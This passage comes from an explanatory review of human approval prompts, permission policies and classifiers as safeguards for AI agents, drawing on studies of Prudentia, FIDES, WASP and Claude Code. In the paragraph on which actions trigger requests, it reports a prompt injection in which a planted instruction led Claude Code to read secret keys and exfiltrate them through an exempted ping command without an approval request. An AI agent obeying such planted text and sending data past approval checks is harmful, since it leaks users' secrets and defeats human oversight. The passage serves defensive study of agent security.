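Label checks therefore reduced requests by a third without changing how the agent planned. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini, with 19.2 requests against 36.8 for FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a set of attacks on browsing agents, the basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, and Prudentia needed none. The user tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the planner to read untrusted text.

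No person took part in these tests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes that a user would approve the requests in a successful run and stop any call that came from an attack. The counts measure how often an agent would interrupt a user, but they don't measure how well the user would answer.

### How well people judge them

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

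A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports Anthropic's finding that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%), and its rate didn't decline. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it was arguing for the classifier as its new default. Even early in a session, though, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, which suggests that asking less often would not be enough to make approvals reliable.

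The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. If so, it would be better to ask one larger question, as Prudentia does, than many small ones. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a malicious item in a list.

The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

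People who write rules in advance don't have to judge every action. In Yan's study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some allowed or denied each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some set standing rules first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that Yan's study had 113 participants and that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

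How well approval works also depends on which actions trigger a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked before running many shell commands that could send data out but exempted `ping`. A planted instruction got the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that `ping` looked up, which sent them to the attacker without a request for approval. In Prudentia, the label check decides when to ask, so hostile text can't prevent the request by manipulating the model, though it may still affect what the user sees in the request. Under the default rule, a decision based on untrusted text is untrusted, so treating the user's "yes" as trusted is an endorsement.

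*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes showing the data's labels and origin in each approval request, but leaves the design and testing of such prompts to future work. Even a clear prompt for one action may hide the combined effect of several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal a forbidden workflow made of permitted steps. It recommends that a request restate the user's intention, identify the exact action and describe the combined consequence. For the 20 complaints, the request would show the user the complete list of customers about to receive refunds instead of asking about each refund separately.
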